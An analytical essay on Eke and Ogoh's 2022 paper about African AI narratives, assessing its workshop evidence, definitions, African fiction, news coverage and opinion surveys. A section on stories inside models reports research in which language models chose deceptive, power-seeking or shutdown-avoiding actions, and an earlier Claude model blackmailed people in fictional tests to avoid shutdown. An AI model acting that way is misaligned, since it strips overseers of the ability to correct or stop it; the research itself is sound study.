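# Eke and Ogoh's "Forgotten African AI Narratives and the future of AI in Africa"

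## The paper, the workshop behind it and what it means by an AI narrative

*Forgotten African AI Narratives and the future of AI in Africa* (2022) is an eight-page commentary by Damian Eke and George Ogoh, technology ethics researchers then at De Montfort University in Leicester, England. It discusses the stories, beliefs and ideas through which people make sense of intelligent machines. Eke and Ogoh claim that most of those circulating internationally come from the Global North, meaning the richer countries, chiefly in Europe and North America, and that African ideas are missing from the discussion or "often forgotten". They think this matters because these ideas influence how people build, use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). If the ideas all come from elsewhere, Africa may end up with systems and rules that fit badly with its people's values.

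The commentary came out on 22 August 2022 in *Ethics in the Age of Smart Systems*, a special issue of the International Review of Information Ethics that grew out of online panels and a symposium in early 2021. The issue's editors, Berendt, Chee and Rockwell, write in *Introduction to Ethics in the Age of Smart Systems* (2022) that a board formed for the issue reviewed every submission. Most of the nine articles deal with topics such as whistleblowers' anonymity or manipulative online games for children. The editors pair the commentary with an article on art made from personal data, as the two pieces that bring culture into a debate usually left to scientists and philosophers.

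Eke and Ogoh both worked on the Human Brain Project, a large European Union programme that built computing infrastructure for brain research, and two of its grants paid for the paper. Eke, a philosopher by background with a doctorate in computer ethics, coordinated the project's data governance, according to his profile for the UNGA76 Science Summit. Ogoh's World Science Forum profile describes a similar supporting role in ethics and data. The project had a strand on "responsible research and innovation", a European Commission policy covering ethics, public engagement, gender, open access and science education. That strand helps explain why a brain project funded an essay on African ideas about machines. Both men worked in it, according to the Ethics Blog (2022), and they cite the policy themselves. Eke has since moved to the University of Nottingham and co-edited a book on responsible AI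 in Africa.

Eke and Ogoh ask four questions: why African narratives are forgotten in the global discussion, what follows for AI development in Africa, how to understand these narratives, and how to make AI "more meaningful and responsible" for the continent.

### The session at Mozilla Festival

Eke and Ogoh looked for answers in a single 60-minute online session, "Forgotten Narratives in AI: Africa's Journey to AI Future", which they hosted at the 2021 Mozilla Festival (MozFest). The Mozilla Foundation runs the festival, a gathering on technology and society, and held it entirely online that year, from 8 to 19 March. The session was part of a group of 24 on who holds power in technology. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Pushing Boundaries* (2021), the group's organisers named Black Lives Matter and data feminism among their influences.

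Sixteen people attended. The hosts split them at random into two breakout rooms of eight and gave them a shared whiteboard in Miro, a program for posting sticky notes and drawing diagrams together. With four questions to discuss in an hour, each room had at most fifteen minutes per question, or less than two minutes per person. The paper reproduces an image of part of the whiteboard and summarises the discussion in prose. It has no transcript, no count of how many people made a given point, and no description of how Eke and Ogoh got from the notes to the summary.

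A meeting like this is a reasonable way to collect considerations. Participants suggested, for instance, that Africa lacks a shared repository of its own AI research, which is worth checking even if only one person thought of it. But the session can't show how widely Africans hold any view. The sixteen participants chose to come, and even if Eke and Ogoh had drawn them at random from some population, a result near 50% would have had a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. Splitting them randomly into rooms made the rooms comparable with each other but didn't make the group more representative of people outside it.

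Findings about public opinion need a different method, such as a large survey. For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries other than the United States, with nationally representative samples and face-to-face interviews in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Afrobarometer's migration report, *Africans support free movement but remain divided on immigration* (2026), is based on 50,961 face-to-face interviews.

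It isn't clear whether the sixteen participants were African. Festival tickets were free, and over 6,000 people from more than 135 countries took part within the first week, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Celebrating Week 1 at MozFest 2021* (2021). Eke and Ogoh do not say where their participants lived, what work they did or how they heard about the session. Health researchers have a standard 32-item checklist of such details for interviews and focus groups, the EQUATOR Network's *Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)*. Its items, reprinted in the review *Patients' experiences across the trajectory of atrial fibrillation*, include how the researchers selected people and the sample's important characteristics. A commentary in an ethics journal doesn't have to follow a medical checklist, but these details would help readers understand whose views the phrase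 "a general belief among the participants" describes.

Before the workshop, Eke and Ogoh had already written in their festival listing, *Forgotten Narratives in AI* (2021), that Africa's philosophical, religious, political and linguistic traditions "are almost forgotten", and the introduction of the published paper contains nearly the same sentence. The sixteen participants therefore came to explain an absence that their hosts had already announced, and the list of questions did not include whether it was real. Eke and Ogoh also wrote in the listing that they hoped the discussion might lead to an African working group on responsible AI, which suggests they saw the hour partly as organising.

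The paper does not always separate what the participants said from what Eke and Ogoh think. Sometimes it is clear whose view is being given. Participants wanted African to-do lists for AI, for example, while Eke and Ogoh "feel" that science education is the urgent item. But the pages on the consequences of the absence mention no participants. The pages on its causes mix reports of the discussion with claims footnoted to published research, so readers can't tell whether a participant made a point and Eke and Ogoh later found a reference for it, or whether Eke and Ogoh supplied both. It is safest to read the paper as their own argument, prompted by a workshop, and to judge it by the reasons it gives.

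### The definitions and the report they come from

Eke and Ogoh define AI narratives as "how intelligent machines in a broad sense are portrayed and talked about" within societies. The idea goes back to the Dutch narrative theorist Mieke Bal, who described narratives as texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that "tell a story". Eke and Ogoh got it through the AI Narratives project, which the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

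The paper starts with the project's report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The Royal Society announced the report on 11 December 2018 in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). The report draws together four workshops, held in 2017 and 2018, with more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others. Its definition of AI narratives includes both fiction and non-fiction about any machine to which people have ascribed intelligence, going back to the golden attendants that the god Hephaestus makes in the *Iliad*.

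The workshops concluded that the prevalent stories have three weaknesses. They give AI a human body, often an exaggeratedly male or female one, they tend to be either utopian or catastrophic, and they come from and depict a narrow range of people. The Royal Society thought this could do practical damage, because inflated hopes can feed a bubble that discredits the field when it bursts, while false fears can produce needless regulation and draw attention from less dramatic problems such as biased decisions and privacy. Participants also spoke of "narrative injustice". Some groups seldom write the stories that circulate or appear in them as protagonists, and the stories may repeat stereotypes about them. Eke and Ogoh make much the same complaint about Africa as a whole, rather than about groups within Western societies.

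Here, though, Eke and Ogoh read more into the report than it contains. They say its underlying message is that narratives from the Global North dominate critical discussion of AI. The report covers the English-speaking West, particularly the UK, and states that this excludes other regions. Its first suggestion for further research is to compare cultures, with Japan as the example: British newspapers refer to the Terminator, while the most familiar intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. The report is therefore evidence that the West's own stories are narrow, but it did not compare them with African ones and cannot show which prevail worldwide. Eke and Ogoh do have some support in the fact that the field's natural source to cite for the world's narratives was a study of one language region. The Cambridge centre knew of the gap and had already begun a follow-up project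 on global AI narratives, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives* also mentions.

Eke and Ogoh use "AI" to mean three things. Narrow or weak AI performs specific tasks. Artificial general intelligence would reason, plan and solve problems on its own, including problems it wasn't built for. Artificial superintelligence, in the definition they borrow, would be self-aware and conscious. They say only narrow AI existed when they wrote, but they want African narratives to inform how people think about all three. General AI looks considerably less hypothetical now, since a single model can write software, solve mathematical problems and hold a conversation. It can also work through much longer tasks than any model could in 2022.

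The narratives are meant to help bring about "responsible AI". Eke and Ogoh take their definition of the term from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who speaks of "human responsibility for the development of intelligent systems" along human principles and values, so that people flourish in a sustainable world. The responsibility rests with the people who make the systems. For Africa, Eke and Ogoh add the condition that the "positive principles and values" central to African narratives should help set the direction, but they do not say who decides which values are positive.

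### One word for four things

Eke and Ogoh define an AI narrative broadly, but the portrayal or talk has to be about intelligent machines. The rest of the paper does not keep to that limit, and uses "narrative" for at least four things, which one would look for in different places.

A narrative in the ordinary sense has characters and events, like the Greek legend of Talos, a bronze automaton who patrols the shores of Crete and throws stones at pirates. Eke and Ogoh mean narratives in this sense when they write of myths, folklore and literary works.

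An imaginary is wider than any single story. The usual definition, from the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, is "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, 2026). Institutions act on imaginaries, so official documents are the place to look for them. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites a study that found competing imaginaries in 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI law. African governments have a strong imaginary of AI. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Iluobe and Selvan read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the African Union and rated the emphasis on development "high" in every one. Rwanda presents itself as a future AI hub for the continent, and Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy. Iluobe and Selvan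 call this a framing, but it has the features of an imaginary. Researchers of African AI were using the term when Eke and Ogoh published. Hassan's doctoral thesis on African imaginaries, *The Globalization of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), distinguishes imaginaries from narratives when it describes imaginaries of AI as entangled with "narratives of economic growth". Eke and Ogoh conflate the two when they write of alternative narratives of what AI "can and should be", or ask for an "afro-futuristic" vision.

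An ethical principle is different again, because it tells people how to act and need not mention machines. Eke and Ogoh's main example is ubuntu, a southern African ethic of relationship and community, often summed up as "I am because we are". The other is ujamaa (they spell it "Ujamma"), a Swahili term for brotherhood or familyhood. Neither portrays an intelligent machine, yet they speak of Africa's "ethical narratives" and warn that global AI ethics will miss out on normative principles if African AI narratives stay forgotten.

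Eke and Ogoh also include the opinions people give to interviewers, writing that without African AI narratives it will be hard to understand Africans' "hopes, fears or expectations of AI". Poushter and colleagues found that 31% of adults in Kenya, 30% in South Africa and 24% in Nigeria were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Only 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI.

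The breadth is defensible because stories convey ethical ideas and influence what people tell pollsters. The Royal Society also wrote of fiction and non-fiction combining into a "narrative ecosystem". But evidence about one of the four is not evidence about the others. Finding no African legend of a thinking machine, for example, would not show whether Kenyans worry about AI, and a government's published strategy may draw little on ubuntu or any folktale.

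## In what sense African narratives are missing

Eke and Ogoh describe African AI narratives as "missing", "forgotten" and, in their conclusion, "uncovered", by which they seem to mean undiscovered. These words could mean that Africans have no stories about intelligent machines, that they tell such stories but nobody has collected them, or that the stories are in print but the people who run the international discussion of AI don't read them.

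The remedy depends on the sense in which African narratives are missing. If the stories don't exist, someone would have to write them. If people only tell them aloud, a folklorist could record them. If they are already in bookshops, most of the work falls to editors, conference organisers and policymakers, many of them outside Africa. Eke and Ogoh don't choose between these possibilities. In a single paragraph, they want people to "identify and promote" African narratives and also want those narratives "to be developed".

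### The workshop's reasons

The MozFest participants thought that AI gets too little media coverage in Africa. If they are right, African journalists produce few accounts of AI, which supports the claim that African AI narratives don't exist, but only for news, not for novels or folktales. The participants also agreed that Africa has few prominent voices in the international discussion of AI and too small a part in designing AI systems. This supports the claim that African ideas go unheard, which could be true even if Africa has many stories about AI.

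Participants in the discussion attributed the lack of African voices to weak science and mathematics education, made worse by corruption and gender inequality. This could well explain a shortage of machine-learning engineers, but it doesn't explain a shortage of stories well, because people can write novels or pass on family stories about spirits without advanced mathematics. Science education matters here only if the people running the AI discussion listen to nobody but engineers.

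Another complaint was that no repository documents African work on AI, and Eke and Ogoh add a reference on whether African scholars can afford to publish. These are reasons to think that African AI research goes unrecorded or is hard to find, but even a complete archive of African machine-learning papers might contain no stories about robots. Later in the paper, Eke and Ogoh mention a growing number of "well-documented initiatives" in African AI, such as the Deep Learning Indaba, an organisation that works to strengthen machine learning on the continent, so even the research can't be entirely undocumented.

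Only one part of the discussion dealt with stories. Participants asked whether Africa has fiction that shows how people there first imagined what machines could be or do. Eke and Ogoh report that the question "remains unanswered" and don't try to answer it. Their paper doesn't name or recount any African novel, film or folktale. It names *Star Trek*, whose communicators resemble smartphones, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Blade Runner*, whose characters many people associate with the risks of robots. These choices could illustrate their point, since even people writing in defence of African stories turn to Hollywood first. The lack of African examples isn't evidence that African stories don't exist, because Eke and Ogoh don't report having looked for any.

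### African fiction about machines

A short search would have found some African narratives. In *My Life in the Bush of Ghosts* (1954), by the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola, a boy lost among spirits meets the Television-handed Ghostess, who shows him his home town and his mother on the palm of her hand. Nigeria's first television station opened five years later. This is an early African idea of what a machine could do, which is what the participants were asking about. But the television only shows pictures while the ghostess does the thinking, so it isn't quite a story about an intelligent machine.

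The Ghanaian novelist Kojo Laing came closer in *Big Bishop Roko and the Altar Gangsters* (2006), where a handful of people mutate into networked cyborgs while everyone else stays human. "Mother of Invention" (2018), a short story by the Nigerian-American writer Nnedi Okorafor, clearly fits Eke and Ogoh's definition. Its heroine, pregnant and alone in a future Nigerian city, lives in an intelligent house that tries to protect her from a deadly pollen storm. The story came out three years before the MozFest session, so the claim that there was no African fiction about AI was already false. But a few titles don't amount to a tradition, and Okorafor grew up in the United States and publishes mainly there, so someone who wanted to know how people in Lagos or Kampala imagine AI might reasonably ask for more stories.

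Critics may also have filed such works under other headings. A 2021 issue of the British science fiction journal Vector, on African science fiction, describes how African writers have to fight to have their work read as science fiction at all. Western readers tend to label anything unreal in an African book as magic realism. In the same issue, Päivi Väätänen uses "Mother of Invention" to contrast Afrofuturism, a term that began with Black American culture, with Africanfuturism, Okorafor's word for science fiction rooted in Africa. A story in the wrong category has been recorded, but a researcher looking for AI narratives will probably miss it.

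More African AI narratives can be found now. Tahzeeb Akram edited *Binary Bisecting* (2023), an AI anthology from the African literary website Brittle Paper, with sixteen poems, stories and essays by writers from countries including Nigeria, Uganda, South Africa, Botswana, Ghana and Sierra Leone. In the opening poem, by Chukwuma Henry Onyekachi, the speaker's mother wove cloth by hand until printed patterns replaced her, and his uncle wrote essays for clients until they could get them from a website. The speaker treats patients and already consults robots about their remedies. He worries that the patients will learn to go to the robots directly.

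In Charlie Muhumuza's story "Love, Incorporated", a lawyer called Trevor signs up with Cupid, a matchmaking system. It calculates from his health data and browsing that 42% of his attraction is to men and 35% to women, and offers him a man as his first match. Trevor objects that he has only been with women, then asks whether the data is confidential. His question is serious because the story seems to take place in Uganda, where the law punishes gay sex with up to life in prison. Eke and Ogoh think outsiders will struggle to understand local fears like this without African narratives.

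Okorafor's novel *Death of the Author* (2025) contains a second novel, *Rusted Robots*, which its heroine writes and sets in Nigeria. According to a review in the Nigerian magazine The Republic, Ankara, a robot with a humanlike body, and Ijele, an AI without one, start as enemies and end up working together to save the Earth.

Given this later work, it is wrong to repeat today that African AI narratives don't exist. The work doesn't count against a paper from 2022, though. It also doesn't settle what the participants asked about early ideas, since Akram writes that she chose AI because a friend said nothing was more topical.

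Unrecorded stories are much harder to check for because they can't be found in a library. Finding them would take interviews in many of the continent's languages, and every work mentioned so far is in English. Eke and Ogoh recommend research to map how people in different African cultures imagine AI, which is the right method for this question. Until someone does that research, the existence of unrecorded African stories about machines is only a possibility.

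### The ogbanje

The stories may be about something other than machines. Rachel Adams, who was a researcher at South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council at the time of the MozFest session, has written a book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence Elsewhere: The Case of the Ogbanje". In the beliefs of the Igbo people of south-eastern Nigeria, an ogbanje is a spirit born as a human child, often one who dies young and returns to the same mother. In Akwaeke Emezi's novel *Freshwater* (2018), several such spirits share the body of a young woman called Ada.

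There is a case for counting ogbanje stories as AI narratives, even though nobody built the ogbanje and it is not a machine even in the broad sense that Eke and Ogoh allow. The stories deal with questions that people now ask about AI, such as whether something that looks and talks like one of the family has loyalties elsewhere. Europeans also had a long history of clockwork figures and legends about bronze men, so a scholar who counts only machines will find many early European narratives and few African ones, and may conclude that Africans had no ideas about minds unlike their own.

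But angels, jinn and talking animals would qualify on the same grounds. Every society would then have a great many AI narratives, and it would be hard to say what was missing from the discussion. Describing ogbanje as forerunners of robots may also be disrespectful to people who believe in them. *Literary Realism, Speculative Fiction, and Queer African Futures in Akwaeke Emezi's Freshwater* (Fourqurean, 2024) appeared in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, although Emezi has called the novel about 5% fiction and the rest memoir.

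It seems better to treat the ogbanje as a source of ideas about non-human minds, which becomes an AI narrative when somebody uses it to talk about AI, as Adams does. Khoza and Ngqula similarly ask in the title of *Artificial Intelligence* whether AI is a revival of "the tokoloshe culture". A tokoloshe is a small, malicious creature in southern African folklore, which in many tellings a witch sends to harm other people. It resembles AI more closely than the ogbanje does because it acts for an owner. People in Africa have not forgotten either creature, but connecting them with AI is new.

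### Who was listening

The claim that African ideas go unheard has the best support, though less than Eke and Ogoh suggest. The University of Oxford's *I am because you are* reports that in March 2020, a year before MozFest, the HSRC hosted a workshop in Cape Town on technology, language and futures "from African perspectives". Jane Taylor, who directs an arts laboratory for puppetry and moving objects, introduced it with a chimpanzee puppet that seemed to come alive even though the audience could see both handlers.

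The HSRC then planned three online workshops with the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge on how people in Sub-Saharan Africa portray and perceive AI, as part of the centre's global AI narratives project. The first was on 10 December 2020, three months before MozFest. The programme, Science Forum South Africa's *African Histories and Philosophies of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), lists Adams as chair and talks by Keith Breckenridge on the politics of machine learning in Africa, Ejikemeuwa Ndubisi on African perspectives on AI, and Samuel Segun on AI ethics for an African audience.

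Eke and Ogoh's paper came out twenty months later but cites none of this, so its readers would not learn that researchers in Cambridge and South Africa had already started on the problem. Eke and Ogoh may not have known about the workshops, but they had probably read about the wider project. According to the programme, the Cambridge centre wanted to find out what different cultures hope for and fear from AI, and "the influences that are shaping those perceptions". Eke and Ogoh use almost the same phrase when they warn that without African narratives no one will understand how Africans see AI or "the influences that shape those perceptions".

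The workshop organisers, however, largely agreed with Eke and Ogoh, and wrote in the programme that many worldviews don't get the attention they deserve. *African narratives in the future of Artificial Intelligence* (Teagle, 2021) reports on a later session in the series, where the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria said that African voices remained notably silent in global debates on AI ethics. The reasons she gave varied by country and included political instability, restricted movement, poor connectivity, a lack of policy frameworks and inequalities in education. Only the last clearly overlaps with what the MozFest participants suggested. But she was talking about who takes part in ethics debates, which is a narrower matter than whose stories circulate. At the same session Chenai Chair, a digital policy researcher, said that narratives across the continent tend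 to present AI as a solution to various challenges, which implies that African narratives about AI do exist.

The Cambridge project ended with a book, Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI*, which Oxford University Press published in 2023. The funders of this research into other cultures' narratives included the ethics unit of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Of the book's 25 chapters, two cover sub-Saharan Africa, four cover China, and two cover Russia or the Soviet Union. Another covers North Africa and the Middle East.

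One of the two Sub-Saharan chapters is Adams's on the ogbanje. The other, by Abeba Birhane, has the same title as her earlier article *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, which argues that Western technology monopolies resemble colonial powers and that the Global South imports their products with little scrutiny. If the chapter follows the article, it is about what foreign companies do in Africa, and Adams's is the only chapter in the book about a Sub-Saharan story. One chapter is a small share for a region of more than a billion people in a book subtitled *How the World Sees Intelligent Machines*, but it is more than "missing" implies.

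### News coverage and the search for a repository

The participants' complaint about the media is easier to check. In *AI hype through an African lens* (2025), Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues analysed 724 online news articles about AI from 26 African countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023. They started with 44,572 links from a news database and kept the 7,699 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline. South Africa and Nigeria accounted for 73% of these. To keep those two countries from dominating the sample, they drew random samples from the countries with the most articles and took every article from the others. They then discarded articles they couldn't open.

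Over 7,000 headlines in nineteen months is hard to call silence, even allowing for duplicates. But the database yielded only three usable articles from Sierra Leone and two each from Niger and Cameroon. The search used English phrases, so it will have missed most coverage in French, Arabic and Swahili. The period also begins more than a year after the MozFest session and includes the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the participants may have been right about 2021.

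More tellingly, the news agency AFP supplied 15% of the articles, and Research Snipers, a technology news site, supplied 13%. The Libyan *Tripoli Post*, for example, ran a Research Snipers piece on machine learning in real estate analysis. Press releases from companies and organisations made up 9% of the sample. The articles rarely used the words "Africa" or "African" but often mentioned Google, Microsoft and ChatGPT. Technology sections carried 36% of the articles and business sections 19%.

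Nkoala and colleagues overstate their own figures when they conclude that Western authors dominate the coverage. African journalists, outlets and content creators wrote 29% of the articles, while Western outlets and journalists wrote 26%. The sample also underrepresents South Africa and Nigeria, which supplied most of the original articles but only about a fifth of those selected. If small newsrooms in other countries rely more on agency copy, the sample will make African coverage look more foreign than what a typical reader sees. Even so, the evidence suggests that by 2023 the main problem was too little African reporting in Africa's AI news, rather than too little AI news.

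International researchers can overlook African news too. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares how news outlets moralise about AI "in global perspective", using almost 9,000 articles from China, India, the Middle East and North America, but none from African outlets.

A repository was already available when Eke and Ogoh's paper appeared. Lanfrica is an online catalogue that links to papers, datasets, projects, software and models for African languages. Its founders described it five months before the paper, in AIhub's *Lanfrica* (2022). They built algorithms to work out which African language a resource uses when its authors don't say. MultiLingual's *Lanfrica launches catalog of African language resources* reports that several languages had two entries or fewer at launch, and that users could submit more. The catalogue partly addresses the participants' complaint about research, but it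 isn't a place to look for folktales or novels about machines.

Chris Emezue, one of Lanfrica's founders, has since presented it as a way to make African AI work in general easier to find. The University of Cape Town's *Making African AI Visible* describes his seminar there, whose title included the phrase "When 'Not Found' Doesn't Mean 'Doesn't Exist'". In the discussion, Jonathan Shock, a professor, said that four groups at the university were working on MRI data without knowing about one another.

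## The argument from missing narratives to worse AI

Eke and Ogoh don't set out in steps why missing narratives should lead to worse AI, but the argument seems to go like this:

1. Narratives about intelligent machines shape how people design, accept and regulate AI.
2. The narratives now in circulation come mostly from the Global North.
3. African narratives would differ from these in ways that matter for the design of AI and for the rules that govern it.
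4. So AI made without African narratives will fit badly with African needs and values.

### Whether stories shape AI

Eke and Ogoh write that narratives increasingly influence AI research, but admit that the impacts are "hard to quantify". Their main evidence comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from the field's leading conference for "science fiction" and its variants. The terms appeared in 83 papers, but 31 of these mentioned them only trivially, for example by noting that someone in a study liked science fiction books. Of the remaining 52 papers, under 1% of the total, ten dealt with robots or AI.

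A few of the 52 papers describe real influence. One team modelled a technique for folding on-screen space on the interstellar travel in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. But 51 of the 83 papers used the search terms only once. Eke and Ogoh cite the study as showing that a growing number of researchers use science fiction, and 37 of the 52 papers date from 2010 or later. However, Jordan and colleagues did not adjust for how many papers the conference accepted each year, though they acknowledge that they should. Their count could also be too low, since an engineer who chose the career because of *Star Trek* has no reason to mention it in a paper.

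Eke and Ogoh also write, without quoting any passages, that French and British policy documents acknowledge the influence of science fiction. The House of Lords committee wrote in its summary of *AI in the UK* (2018) that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. Politicians who bring up popular ideas to correct them haven't obviously based their policy on them, though they may still respond to them. The Royal Society pointed out that policymakers who don't believe a misleading story can still act on it because the public believes it. It also listed the research still missing in 2018, including a large survey of how science fiction affects AI researchers' careers and choice of projects.

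### Stories inside the models

Better evidence has appeared since 2022, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text and researchers can change that text to see how the models change. Eke and Ogoh partly anticipated this three months before ChatGPT came out, when they wrote that the language and data behind AI systems in Africa should reflect African narratives, or northern narratives "may become African reality".

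Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that the AI would deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI, at about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, and adding the same amount about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. The documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots, which is close to what Eke and Ogoh mean by AI narratives.

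The added documents described situations like those in the test, so the models might have learned only the answers to the test questions. Tice and colleagues checked this with questions on other material. The good examples still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but the bad ones made no difference. The benefit of the good examples also remained after the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe.

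Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found something similar. An earlier Claude model had blackmailed people in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspected that it had picked up its expectations of AI from science fiction. They didn't test that suspicion directly, but further training on invented stories about AI behaving well reduced misbehaviour in several such tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. One experiment used 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction, about as much text as a hundred novels. If so little text can change a model's behaviour, a collection of African stories might too, although Kutasov and colleagues used stories that a model had written for the purpose.

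These experiments are the best support for the claim that narratives shape AI, and much stronger than any evidence available to Eke and Ogoh. But they are about whether an AI lies or resists shutdown, and don't test whether stories from one culture make a model better suited to people from that culture.

In *Insidious by Design*, the South African academics McKenna and Tshuma (2026) looked at how models write about Africans. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to complete two stories, one about a character getting out of bed and the other about a character collecting a school-leaving certificate. They repeated each story with twelve names that suggest different South African communities, which produced 96 stories. They also asked each model four questions about development, bringing the total to 112 outputs.

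Characters with Black African names tended to live in or near townships, worry about money and draw on their family's sacrifices. The fathers of Black male characters were often dead or missing. Characters with Afrikaans names had bursaries, timetables and engineering degrees ahead of them. When asked about development, the models gave answers similar to the World Bank's and hardly mentioned African thinkers. Only one of the sixteen answers referred to Dambisa Moyo, the Zambian economist who wrote *Dead Aid*.

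The patterns are plausible, but the study is weak evidence for them. McKenna and Tshuma give no counts for the stories, and they interpreted the stories themselves, knowing the characters' names. Their main comparisons also seem to be between stories with different openings. In one ChatGPT story, Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets and whispers encouragement to himself, and in another, Schalk lists the dates by which he will register at university. Mthokozisi has apparently just got out of bed and Schalk has just finished school, so Schalk's plans may have more to do with the opening than with his name. McKenna and Tshuma call their findings "suggestive rather than definitive". An easy way to test the patterns would be to run each opening hundreds of times and have the stories read by people who can't see the names.

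Even if the patterns hold up, they concern AI's portrayal of Africans rather than African narratives about AI. They would still support the broader idea that it matters whose writing a model learns from. McKenna and Tshuma attribute the patterns to training text dominated by the Global North, but unlike Tice and colleagues, they didn't vary the text.

### What Africans hope and fear

It is easier to accept that Western stories predominate, at least among designers. The examples that Jordan and colleagues give include *Terminator*, *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*, and none is African. They also describe interviews with 22 people who attended a Go match between a human and a machine. When asked about AI, most talked about watching science fiction films such as *The Matrix*. The match appears to have been the one in Seoul in 2016, in which case Koreans have also got their picture of AI from Hollywood.

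It is less clear whether African narratives would differ in ways that matter. Eke and Ogoh doubt that anyone can know Africans' hopes and fears without these narratives, but pollsters can ask people directly, and had already started to in South Africa. *Promise or precarity?* (Roberts, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), published the same year as Eke and Ogoh's paper, used the Human Sciences Research Council's annual survey of social attitudes to report on South African attitudes to automation.

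The finding that about one in three South Africans have never heard of AI comes from a later round of that survey. The original study, *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025), uses questions that the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank, designed for the 2024/25 round. Fieldworkers interviewed over 3,000 people in all nine provinces, in whichever official language each person preferred. *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), written by two of the researchers for The Conversation, reports that 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. Nearly 47% thought its effect on society was largely positive, while 40% had no clear leaning.

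Other surveys make South Africans look much more familiar with AI. Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI* reports on a survey, which a Google executive promoted, in which 55% of South African respondents had used generative AI in the previous year. The survey covered only people who are online, so it missed many of those who hadn't heard of AI.

The wording of questions also matters. In a 2026 survey by the marketing consultancy Human8, which ITWeb reported, 63% of 800 South African respondents said AI had a positive effect on their daily lives, but 62% worried about losing the human touch. Poushter and colleagues asked people to weigh concern against excitement instead of asking about each separately. Someone who likes a chatbot but dreads talking to one at a hospital might find that question hard to answer.

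None of this required anyone to collect narratives. The South Africans whom Junck and colleagues surveyed also gave answers that many Europeans would probably give. They hoped for jobs and better healthcare, feared scams and being replaced by machines, and didn't want AI to care for people unsupervised.

However, surveys mostly record answers to questions that researchers thought to ask, and writing can bring up things they hadn't thought of. *Empower Children in Nigeria to Design the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Adejoro, Arn et al., 2023) describes a writing contest about AI for children aged 10 to 13 at a school in Abuja. Thirty children signed up, and the researchers had eleven essays when they wrote their paper. One child asked for a Hausa computer keyboard. Another brought up polygamy, which a pollster probably wouldn't think to ask about in a survey on AI. The child explained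 that some Igbo people think a man with large farms should marry several wives and have many children to help with the work, and that farm machines would weaken this belief.

Two American high school students who read the essays agreed with much of their content but noticed how often farming came up. Adejoro and colleagues conclude that views of AI are similar in many ways across cultures, with some differences. Most of the differences in the passages they quote come from circumstances, such as unreliable electricity and software that doesn't work in local languages. These differences matter a great deal for design, but they can be explained without different myths about machines. There may be deeper differences too. Adejoro and colleagues cite a study in which Ugandan and Japanese children said what a good robot gatekeeper should do with a child who arrives late for school, and the answers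 differed significantly between the two countries.

Where many people haven't heard of AI, researchers who ask for stories about it have to explain it first, and the explanation is already a narrative. In Abuja, the teachers gave lessons about AI before the contest. One essay was about smart farming, and the passage Adejoro and colleagues quote from it sounds more like a trade brochure than a child's own idea.

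### From missing stories to unsuitable systems

Eke and Ogoh don't give an example of an AI system that failed in Africa because its makers lacked African narratives. They write that systems may not meet people's needs and values, that AI ethics from the Global North may simply be extended to Africa, and that misuse becomes more likely because the systems "will not be sensitive" to African values. The claim about misuse needs a separate argument, because a system can suit its users' values and still be misused, for instance by a government that wants to track its opponents.

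A bad fit also has more direct causes than missing narratives. A speech system that can't understand Hausa probably lacks Hausa recordings. Its makers could discover the problem by testing it with Hausa speakers, whereas collecting African folktales might not reveal it. African narratives might help with subtler questions, such as whether a health chatbot should address a patient alone or include the family, but only if designers read them and have some reason to act on them.

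The broad meaning of "narrative" is a problem here too, because the evidence that narratives shape AI is mostly about science fiction. Film robots may well inspire engineers, but that doesn't show that a moral principle such as ubuntu will.

A more modest argument would avoid most of these difficulties. People who will live with a technology usually know things about their lives that its designers don't, so designers should ask them. This argument would hold even if African narratives were much like everyone else's. Eke and Ogoh come close to it when they write that AI should be "designed for and with society".

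### Epistemic injustice

Eke and Ogoh also think that leaving out African narratives is wrong in itself. They call it "some sort of epistemic injustice", which they define as unfairly discriminating against someone's capacity as a knower because of prejudices about, for example, race, gender or accent.

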